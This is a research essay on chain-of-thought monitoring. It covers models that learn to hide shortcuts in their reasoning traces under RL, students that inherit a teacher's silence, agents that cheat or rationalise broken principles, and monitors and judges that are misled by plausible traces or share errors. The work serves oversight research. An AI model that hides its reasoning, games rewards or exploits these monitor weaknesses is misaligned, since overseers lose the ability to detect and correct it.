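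*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier reinforcement learning studies, while in others the traces stayed readable under pressure. The strength of the pressure probably explains part of the difference, as it did in Baker and colleagues' experiments.

A developer can at least test whether the reward in a training setup depends on the traces. The post on Anthropic's errors suggests changing only the trace in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the model can get a higher reward by writing a different trace, and it may learn to do so.

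### Would a student inherit the silence?

Developers often start training a new model's reasoning on an older model's traces. If the older model has learned not to mention its shortcuts, the new one might learn to hide its own without being penalized itself. The post on Anthropic's errors raises this possibility but does not test it.

There are good reasons to take it seriously. Fine-tuning trains a student model to predict the teacher's text, including the places where the teacher goes from a problem to a shortcut without comment. Students readily copy their teachers' style, and the student models in Koghuashvili's study learned to rationalise from a teacher's traces and answers.

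Filtering could make the problem worse. Imagine a teacher that takes a shortcut in 10% of its solutions, and a developer who deletes every example in which the trace mentions one. If the teacher is silent about a share $s$ of its shortcuts, the share of shortcuts in the remaining data is

$$\frac{0.1\,s}{0.9+0.1\,s}$$

About 1.2% of the remaining examples contain a shortcut if $s$ is 11.2%, Google's starting figure, and about 3.9% do if it is 36.4%, the final figure. In both cases, even if the teacher is fairly candid, the student sees only shortcuts that the traces don't mention. The 1.2% happens to match the share of cheating examples that was enough, after reinforcement learning, to make cheating common in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment. A developer who checks the solutions as well as the traces would catch more of the shortcuts.

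A student might also be unable to leave as much of its reasoning unwritten as its teacher does. It is usually smaller, so by Korbak and colleagues' argument it should need to write more down. A strong teacher may work out how to fool a test without writing anything, while its student has to work out the same trick in text or fail to find it. The student's own reinforcement learning could then lead it to write down more or less of its reasoning.

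Li, Yang and colleagues found that distillation can change how a trace departs from the model's computation. They compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. At 32 billion parameters, the share of mismatches in which the model kept writing without changing its answer fell from 57.6% to 37.4%. The share in which the activations and the text clearly disagreed about whether the model had reached the answer rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. At 7 billion parameters, the first share rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.9%. The distilled models may have inherited these patterns from R1, but the researchers didn't measure R1 itself.

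Google's two training runs would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could collect solutions to the same problems from the model trained with the penalty on its traces and the one trained without it, then fine-tune identical students on each set. They could count how often each student takes a shortcut without mentioning it, before and after reinforcement learning. The two sets would need to contain equally many shortcuts of the same kinds. Otherwise, one student might leave more shortcuts unmentioned only because it had learned to take more of them.

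## Does reading a trace distort the monitor's own judgement?

Reading a trace often distorts a monitor's judgement. In most tests, AI models that saw another model's reasoning became more willing to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. A trace still helps the monitor when it openly describes misbehaviour. A second monitor adds less protection than one might expect, because models tend to miss the same faults.

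### Evidence or conclusion

A monitor that reads a trace is also a receiver, and receivers usually end up with the provider's answer. This is a problem because the monitor's job is to decide whether that answer is acceptable.

A monitor should treat the trace as evidence about the model that wrote it. Suppose an agent that bills a customer for 17 chairs writes "I checked the price list, and 24 euros is correct." The monitor knows only that the agent wrote this sentence. How much that is worth depends on how often the agent writes it when the price is right and when it is wrong. With $F$ for a fault, $\bar F$ for no fault and $t$ for the text, Bayes' rule gives

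$$\frac{P(F\mid t)}{P(\bar F\mid t)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\bar F)}\cdot\frac{P(t\mid F)}{P(t\mid \bar F)}$$

Suppose 10% of invoices have a wrong price, and the agent writes that the price is correct on 95% of the correct invoices and 80% of the wrong ones. That statement lowers the chance that the price is wrong only from 10% to 8.6%, but a monitor that adopts the agent's conclusion will estimate the chance as near zero. An admission is much stronger evidence. If the agent writes "I couldn't find the price, so I'll guess" on 30% of wrong invoices and 1% of correct ones, the chance that the price is wrong rises from 10% to 77%.

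Nothing makes a language model keep evidence and conclusion separate in this way. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the monitored model isn't trying to deceive it.

### The same judge with and without the trace

Most of the direct evidence comes from judges, which are AI models that rate other models' output. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges decide whether answers were correct, once from the question and answer alone and once with the reasoning as well. A miss is a wrong answer the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a right answer it rejects.

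The table shows results for short factual questions, such as when Toyota first came to the United States. Misses are a percentage of wrong answers, and false alarms are a percentage of right answers. Both are calculated from the published figures, which are shares of all answers.

| Answers from | Judge | Misses, no trace | Misses, with trace | False alarms, no trace | False alarms, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
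| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23 | 91 | 26 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17 | 87 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 63 | 8 | 22 |

Claude caught nearly all the wrong answers when it saw traces from the small Qwen model, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones. All three judges missed most of the wrong answers when the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong. This is worrying for oversight because the monitor is often weaker than the model it checks.

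These judges had to answer without any reasoning of their own. Their only options were "certain" and "uncertain", and the table counts "uncertain" as a rejection, so some false alarms may reflect only mild doubt.

Reading a trace can raise a monitor's overall accuracy while making it accept more wrong answers. When GPT-4o judged DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to 500 school word problems, seeing the traces raised its accuracy from 66.4% to 95.0%. But only 22 of the answers were wrong, and GPT-4o accepted 16 of those with the trace, compared with 5 without it.

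A judge that accepts more answers may simply have lowered its bar, or it may have become worse at telling right from wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separate the two with signal detection theory. Let $R_w$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_r$ the share of right answers that it rejects. With $z$ for the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, they calculate

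$$d'=z(R_w)-z(R_r),\qquad c=\tfrac12\big[z(R_w)+z(R_r)\big]$$

Fourteen judges rated 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. When they also saw the reasoning, they accepted 71.4% of the wrong answers, up from 57.6%, and rejected 11.7% of the right ones, down from 23.3%. The average $d'$, which measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed. The average $c$, which is lower when a judge accepts answers more readily, fell by 0.45. The reasoning had therefore mostly made the judges more willing to accept answers. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Luna, which made fewer errors of both kinds with the reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose $c$ barely changed.

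The judges responded to the content of the text. They became slightly stricter when they read generic filler instead of an explanation, and much stricter when they read reasoning about a different question.

If a trace only makes the monitor more lenient, a developer can correct for this by adjusting the threshold at which it raises an alarm. A drop in $d'$ is harder to fix. By the same formula, GPT-4o's $d'$ on DeepSeek-V3.1's factual answers fell from about 2.5 to 0.7, so those traces did more than make the judge lenient. The formula also casts doubt on Tu and colleagues' view that strong judges can make good use of a weaker model's reasoning. Claude's accuracy on the Qwen model's answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its $d'$ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. Its accuracy rose because it had become stricter and three quarters of the answers were wrong.

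Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested a task closer to monitoring. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards behaviour such as preferring delayed rewards, then gave it written principles requiring the opposite. The model increasingly broke the principles while generating arguments that it was following them. A copy of the original Llama model served as the monitor. On all five tasks, training increased the number of violations that this monitor flagged when shown only the answer but approved after reading the trace.

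Such a trace can be faithful, since the model may have reasoned its way to an excuse. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled in at most two of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll counted only the cases in which the trace did harm, so their figures don't show its net effect on the small monitor.

In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), reading the trace helped the monitor detect cheating. GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious agents' runs looked on computer tasks where some agents had cheated. With the threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate runs, it missed 18% of the cheating runs when it saw the full reasoning and 56% when it saw only actions and their results. The legitimate runs have the same average suspicion score in both conditions, which suggests that the researchers removed the reasoning only from the cheating runs, so the gap may be inexact.

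Both kinds of result fit the invoice example. When a cheating agent describes its trick, the monitor can read the admission, while the reasoning behind a wrong factual answer usually makes the answer seem right. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that deliberately misleading reasoning can sharply raise false approvals, but Cai and colleagues found that ordinary explanations misled judges about as much as persuasive ones.

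### Why a second checker may add little

Suppose that two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of $\rho$ and each checker misses a share $m$, the joint rate is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the chance that both checkers miss a fault is $0.01+0.5\times0.09$, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, one checker misses 100. An independent second checker would reduce that to 10, but a correlated one reduces it only to 55.

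Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement won't do, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts this chance agreement. For a multiple-choice question $x$ with options $o$, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the two models give each option. The observed agreement is the average over all questions of

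$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has $k$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1},\qquad \kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

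A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Each of the two checkers above either flags a fault or lets it pass, so their expected agreement is $0.81+0.01=0.82$. With correlated misses, they both flag 85.5% of faults and both miss 5.5%, so they agree on 91%. CAPA is therefore $0.09/0.18=0.5$, which in this simple case equals the correlation.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84). Some of this reflects accuracy, since a capable model will resemble a capable judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's,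 although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Later studies mostly support these findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges still favour their own model family after controls for quality, and that a broad measure of similarity in style doesn't explain this preference. Using a different kind of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models tend to err in the same places.

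Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the correlation into an effective number of judges. For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten judgements from five small open models, each prompted in two ways, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judgements. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

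Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a label in the key is wrong, every accurate judge will disagree with it, and the test will count their answers as a shared error. This matters most for judges that make few errors of their own.

### When the monitor and the model are related

Shared errors are a particular concern if a developer distils the monitor from the model it checks, or distils both from the same teacher. A student can inherit its teacher's habits of reasoning, so both models may accept the same faulty step. That is an inference, and none of these studies tested a monitor distilled from the model it was monitoring, though there is evidence about several related cases.

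In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on solving problems and checking solutions. They measured a checker's value as the accuracy of the solutions it accepts minus the solver's ordinary accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If the checker instead accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 9 points. In the experiments, gains were largest when the checker came from another model family and smallest when models checked their own solutions. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family.

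*Preference Leakage* (2025) comes closest to testing distillation. It finds that judges favour student models trained on data the judges wrote. The judge in that study is the teacher, whereas a distilled monitor would be the student. Preferring one answer over another also differs from failing to notice misbehaviour.

Howe and Carroll's small monitor was also closely related to the model it checked, since it was the same Llama model without the extra training. The monitor that did better came from another model family, but it was also more capable and reasoned before answering. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these three differences.

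*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as less harmful when it appears as their own previous turn in the conversation, but that telling them the action was their own makes little difference. A developer can easily avoid this bias by giving the monitor each action in a new conversation.

All these distortions come from reading traces, which doesn't change the monitor's weights. A developer might also train the monitor on the model's traces to teach it what normal reasoning looks like, and that would change its weights. If the monitor learns to predict the traces, it may acquire the model's habits, and possibly hidden signals if the two share a base model. It would probably be safer to let the monitor read the traces but leave them out of the loss, training it only on verdicts from people or tests. That would still change the weights, and its effect on blind spots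 the monitor shares with the model would need testing.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to have the monitor judge the action before it reads the trace, and to keep both verdicts. In the cases that Howe and Carroll counted, the small monitor's first verdict was correct, so an alarm triggered by either verdict would have caught them all. The alarm could also have sent those cases to a larger monitor that is too expensive to run on every action. This method requires a second pass and produces more false alarms. If each verdict wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, together they can flag up to 10%.

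Cai and colleagues tested a weaker version, in which judges answered the question themselves before rating someone else's answer. When the explanations were written to persuade, answering first raised the rejection of wrong answers by an average of 13%. Instructing judges to be conservative raised it by 25%, but the effect varied from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 for another, so a developer would have to test such instructions on each monitor.

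More evidence supports using monitors of different origin, but another company's model may not be different enough. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. Errors correlated much less between leading models and small open ones (0.07). Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on their own. Weaker judges add independent information but also make more errors. Using another company's model may also mean showing it confidential traces.

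Summaries and paraphrases have the least support. They could remove persuasive wording, but they can also remove information the monitor needs. In *Terminal Wrench*, rewriting the reasoning to leave out explicit mentions of cheating raised the miss rate from 18% to 38%. Li and colleagues, who tested a jury on code-security analyses, warn that a summary can drop a model's doubts and corrections and make its reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The summariser also reads the trace, so it may adopt the model's conclusion before the monitor sees anything. And if the content of an explanation sways judges more than its wording, as Cai and colleagues' results suggest, an accurate paraphrase can still sway the monitor.

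Tools and records give a monitor evidence other than what the monitored model wrote. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that work this way, for example by opening files or looking up sources before giving a verdict. But in *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that such judges can defer to a claim they have just disproved. They gave four judges tools and the full record of an agent's work, along with a false note that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent anyway.

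For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of these reversals followed an investigation that had reached the right conclusion, so more investigation may not help. A trace might influence the judge less than the note did, because the note had about half its usual effect when it appeared in the middle of the agent's record instead of in the judge's instructions.

A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the note also corrected wrong verdicts less often, in 12% of cases, down from 30%. A monitor told to distrust what it reads may likewise ignore a useful admission.

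Making the judge cite specific evidence for each requirement reduced the harmful reversals only from 18% to 16%. Li and colleagues gave their jury the correct answer, but it still labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the jury had to quote code as evidence, it accepted almost no analyses as correct.

It may therefore be better not to let the monitor overrule a direct check. If a program finds that a test failed or that a price differs from the price list, the developer can treat that as an alarm whatever the trace contains. This works only where there is a test to run or a record to consult, and only if the monitored model is kept from altering it.
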